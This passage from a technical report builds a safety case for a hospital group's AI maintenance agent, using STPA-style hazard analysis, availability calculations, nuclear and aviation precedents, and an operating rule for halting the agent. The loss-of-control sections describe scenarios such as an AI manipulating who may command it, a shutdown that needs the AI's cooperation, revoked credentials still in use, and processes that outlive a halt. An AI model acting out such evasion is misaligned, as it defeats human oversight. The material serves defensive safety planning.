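Mylius also shows how to build a safety case from the results. The top claim rests on claims that the developer has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with evidence of protection at the bottom. If the hospital group's paging company moved to a new host, someone could find the scenarios that involve paging and trace them up to the claims they affect.

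### Causes of lost control

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer prompts for STPA's fourth step. (STAMP is the accident model behind STPA.) They take a simple loop in which people control a system containing an AI, and list what could go wrong in each part: the controller's decisions, its process model, the AI system, and the channels that carry commands and feedback. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found them easy to apply.

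Most of their prompts concern the AI's goals or people's misunderstanding of it. They note that commands and feedback will probably travel over ordinary internet connections, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors could cause problems. But in the only scenario they develop for those channels, the AI manipulates the check on who is giving it orders. Someone who used only this table would find little to suggest an ordinary failure such as a broken cable.

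Barrett and colleagues' discussion of dependence is more useful for a hospital. People may hesitate to switch off an AI system even when they see that they should, because too much relies on it. This is another reason a halt command might not be given, and it gets stronger each year that the agent does more of the maintenance. Barrett and colleagues also stress that controls tend to weaken gradually when nothing has gone wrong for a while, so there may already be several weaknesses when a triggering event comes. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything.

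### Google's pilot on service reliability

The best evidence that STPA finds problems of this kind in software comes from Google, which first used it in 2020. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot on service reliability. According to figures Mylius cites from Google's account, they found defects, and fixing these beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. People with an interest in the method made that judgement in hindsight.

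Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 outage that closely resembles the hospital group's lost-feedback scenario. One Google program reduces the computing allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. It received usage figures that were far too low for an important service and scheduled a large cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks to give someone time to intervene. But it sent no notice of the pending cut, so nobody intervened, and the service failed when the cut took effect. A safety case could truthfully have included the claim that "every large reduction waits for weeks before it takes effect".

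The flaw was in the feedback. Google's engineers report that such flaws are common, and that designers generally understand how commands travel better than how information comes back. Holthaus adds in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that teams often find missing or inadequate feedback as soon as they draw their control structure. Drawing the diagram is therefore worth an afternoon of the hospital group's time, even if the group never finishes the analysis.

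A later analysis at Google examined the system that puts road closures on Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list, and its design relied on the map already matching the previous one. If a command to close a street was lost, the next two lists would both contain the closure, so the system would find no difference and never try again. A halt service that records an agent as "stopped" because it sent the command has the same flaw. Thomas and colleagues report that the Google analysis found seven critical design flaws in 26 hours of engineers' time, after the design had been approved and was ready to ship.

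Thomas and colleagues also say that STPA has several times identified flaws that caused a major outage weeks later. They fairly present this as evidence that the method finds real problems, but it also means that the outages happened even though somebody already knew about the flaws.

### One coding agent, three methods

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest application of STPA to frontier AI so far. It uses STPA and two related methods to study an AI coding agent working inside a generic frontier developer, which the paper reconstructs from public documents. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm, so a halt that works too late counts as a loss of control.

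STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is for systems that exist mainly in documents. The analyst reads a description of how people intend to run the system and checks whether each control loop has a controller, a command and feedback. AI developers don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and laws. Their analysis found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items.

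Many of the monitoring items concern quantities, such as whether a 30-minute delay before human review is short enough for a fast agent, but the larger gaps concern authority. The documents name an executive who can allow temporary use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops. They also don't say who maintains the access policy, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, or who reports incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may have assigned these jobs without saying so. The omission is still serious for a safety case that relies on halting the model, because staff could be left to work out who can order the halt during an outage.

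One of their rules for STECA is to treat a practice as present if it is so common that silence would not suggest its absence, and to ask only who manages and checks it. That is sensible for a study of governance, but an analyst looking for infrastructure assumptions should list even the things everyone supposes a large company has, such as backup power and a staffed night rota.

In the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues modelled a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. They highlight a case in which the safety team's command to kill an instance of the model arrives after the model has done harm. The signal may have been held in a queue or lost on the way. Even if nothing broke, the team may have understood the danger immediately but been delayed by its own approval procedure.

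A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into the 35 types in the published table. Several would help the hospital group directly:

- The path that carries the command is broken.
- Staff withdraw a permission, but the AI keeps using a credential issued earlier.
- The shutdown works only if the AI cooperates, and the AI is not responding.
- Processes that the AI started continue after it stops.
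- The halt interrupts an operation after it has deleted the old data and before it has written the new.

Their table has no entry for a kill command of the wrong duration. This is consistent with the method's rules, because killing an instance is a single act, but a hospital that halts its agent during an outage will have to restart it and could do so too soon. Their safety constraints go further than the seven requirements above, because they require a system to avoid each hazard, to detect and leave it if it occurs, and to recover from any loss. The hospital group has no recovery requirement yet and should add one, for example that staff can identify and reverse every change the agent made while scoring was down, even if the main log has a gap.

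### Gradual drift

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is used to find problems that build up through ordinary work. The analyst describes the system as a set of activities that depend on one another, considers how much the result of each normally varies, and asks what happens if several results are only barely acceptable at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns.

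In the most important case, controls meant to back each other up all weaken together. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to work faster and cut false alarms, and eventually the same problem can get past every control.

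In the other patterns, the monitors are not tuned for a new model's behaviour, agent-written code gradually becomes the standard for judging later code, and reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its work and are inclined to accept it.

Drift can also change how much harm an outage does. Suppose the hospital group extends the agent's work to the pharmacy system in March, drops the second person on call in June, and raises the threshold for holding a change in September because the reviewer gets too many pages. A ten-minute failure of the scoring model that would have been harmless in January could be dangerous in October. The group's January STPA would not show this unless someone updated it.

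### Whether infrastructure belongs in the background

The FRAM model has six activities. The analyst examines how the four foreground activities vary and treats the two background activities as stable. One of the background activities is the supply of computing, network access and logging. Carlucci and colleagues also leave out conditions that normally hold, such as monitoring models being deployed, and resources they describe as always available, including reviewers' time. They drafted a fifth pattern in which the infrastructure behind the controls deteriorates, but discarded it because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

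Carlucci and colleagues have good reasons for this. Every model has to leave something out, and theirs covers a single coding task, during which servers and networks usually stay up. FRAM is meant for everyday variation, so a sudden outage fits it poorly, and their STPA already includes broken command paths. Keeping software running is also a mature engineering discipline with its own measurements and tools, so a safety paper that repeated its advice would add little. They also deserve credit for reporting what they discarded, since most authors don't.

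Ordinary quality management usually gives a service a small allowance for failure, and users complain if the service exceeds it. Nobody complains when a monitor stops, because the agent carries on and may even run faster. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that such allowances don't suit losses that must never happen. A team could meet its reliability target for a monitor and still leave a powerful agent unwatched for an hour, so somebody has to make a safety decision about whether that hour is acceptable.

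Infrastructure also varies in the way FRAM is meant to study. A log that arrives a few minutes late, a monitor that slows down at busy times and a reviewer with a long queue are all working normally. In the model, the same background activity supplies both the agent's computing and the monitor's logging, so it is an obvious place to look for problems that affect both. The single-task timescale is also hard to reconcile with drift over weeks and months. To study drift, Carlucci and colleagues moved the other background activity, the setting of policies, into the foreground. They could have done the same for infrastructure. Their account of drift includes growing workloads competing for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention, which is in tension with treating reviewers' time as always available.

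Leaving infrastructure out was reasonable for an exploratory study of one coding task, but it would be a mistake in a safety case for a system that runs every night. If the hospital group uses FRAM, it should either bring infrastructure into the foreground or record the assumption "computing, logging and reviewers remain available" in its register.

### Fault trees and FMEA

Engineers could analyse the loss of a component long before STPA. In a fault tree, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, marking whether one cause is enough or several must coincide. In FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), the analyst records how each component can fail and what effects the failure would have. Both methods work well with probabilities because the analyst can attach a failure rate to each component and combine the rates.

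A fault tree for the hospital group might have "unscored changes continue and nobody can halt the agent" at the top. This happens only if both scoring and the halt fail. The identity service appears under both failures, so losing it is enough to cause the top event. The fault tree is arguably a quicker way to find this shared dependency than sorting a long list of STPA scenarios, provided the analyst knows that both safeguards use the identity service.

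Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, object that these methods break a system into parts and analyse each separately. That works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops. Failures must also be random, which is rarely true of software or people. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are among the method's leading developers, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of setting out the comparisons.

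One of their examples suits a fault tree rather well. When the Boeing 787's batteries failed in 2013, valves should have opened to direct smoke out of the aircraft, but the battery failure also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system, so the valves couldn't move. This is a common-cause failure, and a fault tree that included the power supply would have shown it. Their other examples support their argument better. In one, pilots couldn't slow their aircraft on a very wet runway because its software had not registered the landing, even though no part had failed.

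Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees and FMEA because gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event, and dangers can arise from how parts interact. They rejected numerical risk estimates because catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so it has no historical rate. These reasons are much weaker for lost services, because an outage is a clear triggering event and companies have years of outage records.

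| Method | Where the analyst starts | What it could find in the hospital group | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | A command and its feedback | Two teams each think the other is on call | How often anything fails |
| STECA | A written plan of who controls what | Nobody has authority to restart the agent | Practice that differs from the plan |
| FRAM | Everyday work and how it varies | A year of small changes has removed the safety margin | Sudden outages, if infrastructure stays in the background |
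| Fault tree | One unwanted event | The identity service alone can defeat scoring and the halt | Accidents in which nothing breaks |
| FMEA | One component | Everything that stops when paging stops | Combinations of failures |

The methods work best together. The hospital group could use STPA to find out which failures matter, then draw fault trees for those that involve services with outage records. It should not force a probability onto every scenario. The group can use records to estimate the chance that the paging service fails on a given night, but the chance that two teams misunderstand the rota is mostly guesswork, and the group would do better to fix the rota.

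### Disagreement, effort and unrecorded assumptions

As Carlucci and colleagues say, two competent analysts will produce different results with STPA because they have to judge what counts as a controller, where the system ends and how to group scenarios. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, whose benefit is that others can inspect the judgements. That is true, but an inspector who shares the analyst's blind spots will not notice what the diagram leaves out. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that using a language model to draft scenarios can skew what people consider, so their lists are best treated as candidate scenarios.

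Relying on public documents also limits the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues found this less of an obstacle than they had expected, because the documents were enough to build a plausible control structure. But a published description shows how a company intends to work, and FRAM in particular requires watching people do the job. They could not confirm that any of their hazards exists at a real developer, and they declined to rank the hazards because they lacked data. The hospital group can get better evidence by watching a night shift and measuring the time from page to response.

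Estimates of the effort STPA requires vary widely. The road-closure analysis took 26 hours, Falzone and Treynor Sloss say each analysis takes weeks of engineers' time, and the pilot took two people working part-time five months. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A control structure at Google typically has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with only four was enough to reveal missing feedback.

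Getting people to use STPA seems harder than teaching it. According to Holthaus, registration for Google's first three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed the workshop but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Choosing the right level of detail for the diagram was particularly difficult, and Google's trainers found that two days were not enough to teach it. A hospital without STPA specialists should probably hire someone to guide its first analysis.

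Nobody seems to have established how often STPA users write down the assumptions their analysis depends on. STPA's four steps don't require it. The handbook covers warning signs in a separate chapter, and the road-safety checklist used earlier in the hospital audit comes from a method that adds listing and monitoring assumptions as separate steps. Among the AI studies, Mylius states the limits of the analysis, including that it covers only the period after deployment, but does not list the services that must be running. Carlucci and colleagues list their starting assumptions with sources for each, and mention in an appendix that they assume reviewers have time and monitors work. Because they analyze a generic company, those assumptions have no owner and no warning sign.

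In a real safety case they need both. Whenever the hospital group decides that a scenario is too unlikely to design against, such as the paging company and the mobile network failing on the same night, it is making an assumption. It should enter that assumption in the register the same day, with the name of the person who made the decision.

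## Calculating safeguard availability and setting operating limits

The hospital group needs a rough estimate of a scenario's likelihood before it can call the scenario too unlikely to design against. Four short calculations provide such estimates. Most of their figures are assumptions, which the group would replace with numbers from its own logs, contracts and rotas. The results also help with the harder decision of how long the agent may keep working after a service fails.

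### Hours without a score

Availability is the share of time for which a service works. It equals the average running time before a failure, divided by that time plus the average repair time. Suppose the vendor's scoring model is available 99.9% of the time. Because the system fails open, the agent carries on without it, and in a year

unscored changes = (1 − availability) × hours in a year × changes per hour

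The model is down for 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours. During that time the agent, at 600 changes an hour, makes 5,256 unscored changes. The system would normally have held about 53 of them. Checking all 5,256 by hand at five minutes each would take 438 hours. The repaired model could score them afterwards and leave only about 53 for a person to check, but all the changes would already have taken effect.

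The yearly total doesn't show how the downtime is spread. It could be a fault of 86 seconds every day, which lets through about 14 changes at a time, or a single night's outage that lets through more than 5,000 in a row, many of them building on earlier ones. The total also depends on what the vendor counts as downtime. A model that gives every change the same score is "available", as Cloudflare's older bot detector was when it scored every visitor zero. The vendor may also exclude planned maintenance, which can account for most of the time a safeguard is unavailable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance *Station Blackout* (1988) puts the unavailability of backup generators at US nuclear plants due to testing and maintenance at about 0.007, or about 61 hours a year.

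Recent outages suggest that 99.9% availability is a reasonable guess for a good year but optimistic for a bad one. In the overlapping AI outages of September 2026, Claude's errors lasted nearly three hours, about a third of the downtime that 99.9% allows in a year, though some requests got through. A customer who lost Exchange Online for the whole of its nearly 24-hour outage in November 2026 had at most about 99.7% availability that year. Both outages made the news because they were unusually large, so the group should ask its vendor for several years of records.

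### Four services and one reviewer

A risky change gets a decision in time only if several things work together. Suppose the scoring model, the network and the identity service are each available 99.9% of the time, the paging service 99.95%, and the reviewer answers in time on 95% of occasions. If these are independent, the chance that all of them work is their product:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.95 ≈ 0.947

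So the claim "a trained person decides on every risky change in time" is true for about 94.7% of risky changes. The system holds about 144 changes a day, so roughly eight would not get a timely decision. Staffing accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Making all four services perfect would raise the result only to 95%, whereas improving the reviewer's figure to 99% would raise it to 98.7%.

But staffing may not account for most of the harm. A late review only delays a change, which matters if the change is urgent, while a scoring failure lets the change go ahead. Over a year, about 2,600 risky changes would wait too long for the reviewer, and about 53 would take effect without review because the scoring model failed. The group should count these separately, because one bad change among the 53 could do more damage than all the delays.

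Assuming independence hardly affects this calculation. If the services tend to fail together, their downtime overlaps and availability is slightly higher, though never above 95%. The inputs are a bigger problem. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such a calculation probably gives only a rough order of magnitude, partly because some dependencies, such as internet routing, have no stated availability. *The Calculus of Service Availability* discusses a rule of thumb used by Google's engineers, the "rule of the extra 9", which requires each critical dependency to have one more nine than the service that relies on it. A safeguard that must work 99.9% of the time therefore needs dependencies at 99.99%, which one person on a night shift will never reach.

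The assumed 95% happens to match the lower of the NRC's two reliability targets for backup diesel generators, which should start and run 95% or 97.5% of the times a plant needs them. A plant can tolerate a generator that fails one time in 20 because the plant has others and must also be able to withstand hours without any of them. The hospital group has one reviewer at night and hasn't yet worked out how long it can manage without that reviewer.

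The NRC guidance also includes a sensible check on the figure. Operators calculate each generator's reliability over its last 20, 50 and 100 demands, average the results for the reactor unit, and compare them with thresholds of 90%, 94% and 95% respectively. The hospital group could do the same with pages, separately for each shift. The last 20 pages would reveal a recent decline, and the last 100 would be less sensitive to chance. At six pages an hour, the group would soon have plenty of data, but almost none of it would come from the unusual nights that matter most.

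### Two monitors that fail together

Suppose the group adds a second scoring model, also unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time, which is about half a minute a year. Engineers correct this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that it has in common with its partner. For two components with unavailability Q,

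both down ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With β = 0.1, the result is about one in ten thousand, or 53 minutes a year. That is 100 times worse than the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures.

The 0.1 is an assumption, but nuclear regulators have data to compare it with. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists "alpha factors" for equipment at US nuclear plants. An alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable both components. Because each such event counts as two component failures, an alpha of 0.02 corresponds to a beta of about 0.04.

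| Basis | Alpha | Beta | Both monitors down, minutes a year | Unscored changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Typical pair of nuclear components, 1997–2015 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 22 | 220 |
| Typical pair, 1991–2005 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 42 | 420 |
| The assumed figure | – | 0.1 | 53 | 530 |
| Water-intake screens that clog in extreme conditions | 0.15 | 0.27 | 140 | 1,400 |

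The screens have the highest factor in the data because they filter water from the same source, and a storm that fills it with debris can clog them all. Two AI monitors that read the same log or run on the same cloud host are probably more like the screens than like two ordinary pumps. Beta is 1 for some causes, such as a bad file that crashes both copies of the same program.

Buying the second monitor from another company helps less than it seems to. NRC guidance notes in a footnote that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and two AI vendors may well have built their products on the same underlying model.

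Ma and Kvarfordt's nuclear data also exclude failures that come from equipment outside the components, such as a shared power supply, because analysts are supposed to model those separately. The beta factor therefore covers only the shared causes that remain after someone has traced the known ones. If both scoring models log in through the hospital group's identity service, and that service is available 99.9% of the time, its outages alone take both models down for 8.76 hours a year, ten times the 53 minutes.

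### A queue that outgrows the reviewer

When the vendor's model is down, the group could fall back on a simple rule that holds any change to certain systems. A crude rule flags more changes than a good model. Suppose it flags 5% of them, so the reviewer receives 30 an hour instead of six. At five minutes a case the reviewer clears 12 an hour, and

cases waiting = (arrivals per hour − cases cleared per hour) × hours

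The queue grows by 18 cases an hour. Trouble starts after only 20 minutes, when six cases are waiting and a new one will wait half an hour. After two hours, 36 cases are waiting and a new one will wait three hours. If the scoring model then returns and arrivals drop back to six an hour, the reviewer will need another six hours to clear the backlog.

The group would need three reviewers to keep up with the fallback rule at full speed. It could instead slow the agent to 120 changes an hour, a fifth of its usual speed, which would bring the reviewer's load back to six.

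This calculation treats cases as arriving at even intervals. Real ones come in bunches, so there is some waiting even when the reviewer is fast enough on average. With random arrivals and varying review times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of

arrivals ÷ (cleared × (cleared − arrivals))

in hours, with both rates per hour. At six arrivals an hour the wait is five minutes, and at ten it is 25, although a reviewer who clears 12 still seems to have time to spare. The five minutes a case is also a figure for an ordinary night. If unfamiliar cases during an outage take ten, the reviewer can clear only six an hour and has no slack at all. A tired reviewer might also start approving cases without reading them. The queue would then get shorter, and on a dashboard this would look like an improvement.

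### Outages at the worst moment

Average availability is the chance that a service is working at a random moment. The safety case depends on the chance that it is working when the agent is about to do something harmful, which can be much lower.

Suppose emergencies such as storms, floods and power cuts take up 1% of the year, about 88 hours, and half of the scoring model's 8.76 hours of downtime occurs during them. The model is then available only 95% of the time during emergencies, though its yearly availability is still 99.9%. The agent probably also has more unusual work to do in those hours. Waymo faced both problems during the San Francisco blackout.

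Staffing can change even more. About 6,400 people were at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant before the earthquake of 11 March 2011, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). By 15 March about 700 remained, and for a few hours that day about 70. Many of those who left had no part in the response, and the owner sent reinforcements. But the emergency centre five kilometres away, which was supposed to coordinate the response, never had its full staff because of damaged roads and traffic. A reviewer who answers 95% of pages on ordinary nights might be unable to reach a desk during a similar disaster.

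The group can't use average availability to assess the risk from an attacker, who can disable the monitor before acting. For attacks, the group should ask what someone would have to disable and how long staff would take to notice. Availability calculations still help the group decide where to spend money, but they aren't a basis for limiting how long the agent may run without a service, because that limit depends on what happens during an outage rather than how often outages occur.

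### Coping time and the US blackout rule

Coping time is how long a system stays safe after losing a given service. Nuclear engineers have to calculate it because a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the equipment that removes the heat needs electricity. Slides from Tokai University (2025) quote a design requirement that a plant's short-term safety must not depend on off-site services such as electricity and firefighting. Designers must also determine how long the plant can safely go without those services.

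In the United States, the concern grew out of numerous reports of backup diesel generators that failed to start or keep running, according to NRC's *Item A-44*. Since 1988 the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.63 Loss of all alternating current power* has required plants to withstand a station blackout for a specified time and then recover. A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency generators, though batteries may still work. The specified time depends on four things:

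- how many spare generators the plant has
- how reliable they are
- how often it is likely to lose grid power
- how long the grid will probably take to come back

The NRC guidance uses these to set a minimum of two to 16 hours. Some plants whose generators have a poor record must plan for the next longer period, such as eight hours instead of four. The operator must then show by analysis that the plant can last that long, and must keep the assumptions behind the analysis available for inspectors.

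A hospital group could borrow several parts of this analysis. It has to start from a bad moment, after the reactor has run at full power for at least 100 days and there is the most heat to remove. For the hospital agent, that might be a Friday evening, halfway through moving a patient database, with agency nurses due at 7 am. The analysis also covers everything the plant needs to cope, including battery charge, water, compressed air and instruments.

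The rule also lets an operator skip the coping analysis if a test shows that the plant's alternate power source can supply the essential equipment within ten minutes. A second scoring model could serve the same purpose, provided it doesn't share the first model's weaknesses.

*Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2021) describes how Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant coped successfully with a blackout in 2001. Salty fog cut both power lines to the plant. One emergency generator could not deliver its power because of a damaged panel, and the other did not start. Cooling that did not need mains power kept the core safe for about two hours, until staff connected a spare generator. The reactor had shut down the day before, which helped.

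The US blackout rule assumed that a blackout would affect only one reactor on a site, as the NRC later noted. At Fukushima, five of the six units lost their mains supply within minutes. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the orders the agency had issued after that accident into general requirements. The blackout rule may change, because the NRC is now revising its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025 (tracked in NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*).

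### What lost power did at Fukushima

Japanese designers had a written assumption about how long power could be out, which anyone could have challenged. *Long-term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (The Japan Times, 2011) quotes a note to Guideline 27 under which "no particular considerations are necessary" against a long loss of mains power, because staff could be expected to repair the lines or the emergency supply. TEPCO, the plant's owner, also acknowledged that its design had assumed single failures and had not sufficiently considered a natural event that would disable several systems at once.

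The earthquake cut grid power, and the diesel generators started within about a minute. The first tsunami wave arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries. The National Research Council's account of what followed in Units 1 and 2 is probably the best available lesson on failing open and failing closed.

The circuit that controlled Unit 1's cooling valves ran on battery power. It was designed to respond to losing that power as it would to a burst pipe, and it commanded all four valves to close. This is safe when a pipe bursts, but in the blackout it stopped the cooling. Two of the valves were out of reach, and staff could not reopen them without mains power. The operators had no working indicators and at first assumed that the cooling was still on. They took about three hours to realise that it was not, and the site's emergency centre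 took about eight.

In Unit 2, operators had started a different cooling system just before the power failed. Its valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days although nobody could monitor or control it. Staff initially thought that Unit 2 was in more trouble than Unit 1.

Unit 2 got its three days partly through luck, because the valves would have stayed shut if the operators had acted a little later, so its case doesn't show that failing open is better. The designers of Unit 1's circuit had chosen a safe response to one failure without working out what it would do in another. The three hours of confusion also matter, because if the hospital group can cope for four hours without a service and staff take three to find out that it has gone, they have one hour left to act.

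Unit 3's batteries survived the flood, so its operators could still control the cooling. On the second night they switched off a working cooling system before its replacement was ready, and then could not open the valves that the replacement needed. The core went without cooling for more than six hours. Unit 5 had also lost its mains supply, and Okamoto reports that its batteries could last eight hours at most. Staff recharged them from a surviving generator at Unit 6. Unit 5 was already shut down for inspection and had much less heat to remove, so it reached a safe state.

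Okamoto observes that instruments and controls need little power and that even a small supply can give operators more time. This suggests that the hospital group should give the halt command and the list of recent changes their own backup battery and mobile connection, which would cost far less than a second data centre. The emergency procedures at Fukushima were written for working control panels, so staff who read them by flashlight found that they did not apply. The hospital group should therefore keep its procedure on paper, and the first step should not require logging in.

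### What an aircraft may fly without

Airlines face the hospital group's question before every flight, because something on a large aircraft is often out of order. Since 1953, airlines in the United States have used minimum equipment lists, which set out which items may be broken at take-off and on what conditions. With some exceptions, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.213 Inoperative instruments and equipment* prohibits taking off with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved list.

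The most useful feature is that any item missing from the list has to work by default. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, exempts only items that have nothing to do with safety, such as passenger entertainment. If an item that nobody has considered fails, the aircraft stays on the ground until somebody considers it. In the hospital group's present system, a service that nobody has considered can fail while the agent keeps running. The US rules, as copied in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, also keep off the list any equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safety in all operating conditions.

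A sample EASA entry for aircraft outside commercial air transport allows the autopilot to be out of order if the flight doesn't require it and it has been deactivated. Maintenance staff get guidance on making sure it can't engage in flight. Staff should likewise disconnect a scoring model that returns nonsensical scores, because the rest of the system would otherwise keep acting on them.

The lists also set deadlines for repairs. An item in category B needs repair within three calendar days, not counting the day someone discovers the fault (Bentley, 2017). In Britain, CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list* requires an airline to identify to the regulator whoever controls its procedures for extending a deadline, and expects the people who authorise extensions to be suitably trained. A hospital workaround meant to be temporary can easily last for years if nobody has to sign off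 on it.

The comparison is limited because the list governs whether an aircraft may take off, whereas the hospital group's agent is already at work when a service fails. The group therefore needs a list for starting and restarting the agent, and coping times for failures while it is running. The group has an advantage over a pilot because its agent can usually stop where it is.

### Stopping, continuing or slowing down

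Here is what each choice would mean if the scoring model failed for two hours, assuming the reviewer approves the held changes:

| Choice | Changes that take effect | Changes delayed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 1,200 | None | About 12 risky changes go ahead unseen |
| Fail closed | None | 1,200 | Urgent maintenance is late |
| Fallback rule, full speed | 1,164 | 36 | The reviewer falls three hours behind |
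| Fallback rule, one-fifth speed | 240 | 960 | The rule misses some risky changes |

It makes sense to stop the agent as soon as the outage begins and, if the outage lasts, to restart it slowly for urgent work only. If the agent continues without scores, the danger begins with the first change. At ten changes a minute, of which 1% are risky, there is a 5% chance of an unseen risky change within about 31 seconds and a 63% chance within ten minutes. Most risky changes are probably harmless, since otherwise the agent would not be worth using, but nobody knows which ones. Delay does very little harm in the first few minutes, but more with each hour.

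How soon the agent should restart depends on which tasks are waiting. Suppose an agency nurse needs an account within an hour, a certificate that lets wards see laboratory results expires in nine hours, and security updates can wait three days. The hospitals can then cope without the agent for one hour. If someone in IT can open accounts by hand, that rises to nine hours. If the agent also renews certificates a week before they expire instead of on the last day, it rises to three days. Both changes are easy to make, and they make it much easier to choose the cautious option when something fails.

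When faults are short and frequent, restarting the agent can take much longer than the faults themselves. Suppose the year's 8.76 hours of downtime come as one 86-second fault every day, and each restart requires half an hour of checks. The agent would then lose about 190 hours a year. Staff would soon look for a way to skip the checks, so the rule should let the agent resume by itself after a brief pause in which nothing went unscored.

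### A one-page rule for the hospital agent

Before adopting this rule, the group changes the default setting so that unscored changes wait. It also enforces the time limits on its own servers, which reject the agent's changes when a limit runs out, so that a stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

| What must work | If it fails, the agent may continue | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Not at all: unscored changes wait | After 30 minutes, the duty manager may allow slow running |
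| Log | For 30 seconds, about five changes | Pause, with no slow running |
| Identity service | For 30 seconds | Pause, with no slow running |
| Halt service | Not at all | The servers refuse every change |
| Reviewer on duty | For 20 minutes after an unanswered page; a second person gets the page after ten | Pause until a named person is on duty |
| Paging service | Until the end of the shift, if the reviewer watches the list of held changes and confirms this every 15 minutes | Pause |
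| Any two of these | Not at all | Pause, with no slow running |

1. A network fault counts as the loss of every service it cuts off. So does the loss of anything that the table leaves out, until someone has decided otherwise in writing.
2. When the agent pauses, it finishes or reverses its current step, and the servers cancel its scheduled jobs. Staff receive a list of maintenance due in the next 24 hours and do the most urgent items by hand.
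3. Slow running means at most 120 changes an hour, only for work due within a day, with the fallback rule holding doubtful changes for the reviewer. It ends automatically after four hours.
4. The reviewer may pause the agent at any time without asking anyone. Only the duty manager may start slow running. The head of IT operations and the head of clinical safety may together extend it once, for four hours, and must record why.
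5. The agent returns to normal when the failed service has worked for 30 minutes, the agent has loaded the current list of permissions, and fewer than three cases are waiting. The scoring model must first score every change made without it, and the reviewer must check those it would have held. For the first hour the agent makes at most 120 changes.
6. After a pause of less than five minutes in which no change went unscored or unlogged, the agent may resume by itself, but no more than three times in a shift.

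The agent can make up to 480 changes in four hours at the reduced speed. If the fallback rule misses half of the changes that the scoring model would have held, two or three risky changes will get through, compared with about 24 if the agent had continued at full speed without any check. The group can estimate the real miss rate by applying the rule to last month's changes.

Slow running also conflicts with an STPA requirement that allowed no restart until scoring worked. The group should amend that requirement openly and analyse "start slow running" as a new command, with its own ways of going wrong. The half-hour wait before slow running can begin is reasonable only while the shortest coping time is about an hour, and the 30-second limits can't be relied on until a test shows that the servers enforce them. If nobody can reach the duty manager, the agent stays paused and staff work through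 the list by hand.

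## Testing the system with services degraded or removed

Under the hospital group's operating rule, the servers should refuse the agent's changes 30 seconds after the identity service fails. To find out whether they do, someone has to make the identity service fail and watch how the servers respond. Engineers call this fault injection, which means deliberately breaking or slowing a component to see how the whole system responds.

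A test programme can run in this order:

1. Choose an assumption from the register.
2. Write down the expected safe response, with numbers.
3. Remove, slow or corrupt the service in a copy of the system.
4. Measure what the agent, the safeguards and the staff do until everything is back to normal.
5. Repeat under heavy load and with two services lost at once.
6. Run a short drill on the live system, with a way to abort it.

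The second step is easy to skip. If nobody wrote down beforehand that the agent should stop within 30 seconds, and it stops after four minutes, people will probably just report that it stops.

### Fault injection, chaos engineering and disaster drills

Chaos engineering applies fault injection to large networked systems. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, describe its purpose as finding weaknesses and fixing them before they cause failures in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that disabled parts of Netflix's own service. Existing tools can run a planned experiment automatically, but Kikuta and colleagues note that people still have to plan it and repair the system afterwards, which takes expertise in several fields. They built a system that uses language models for the whole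 cycle. The hospital group could use a similar system to suggest tests, but that system should not depend on the same vendor as the agent.

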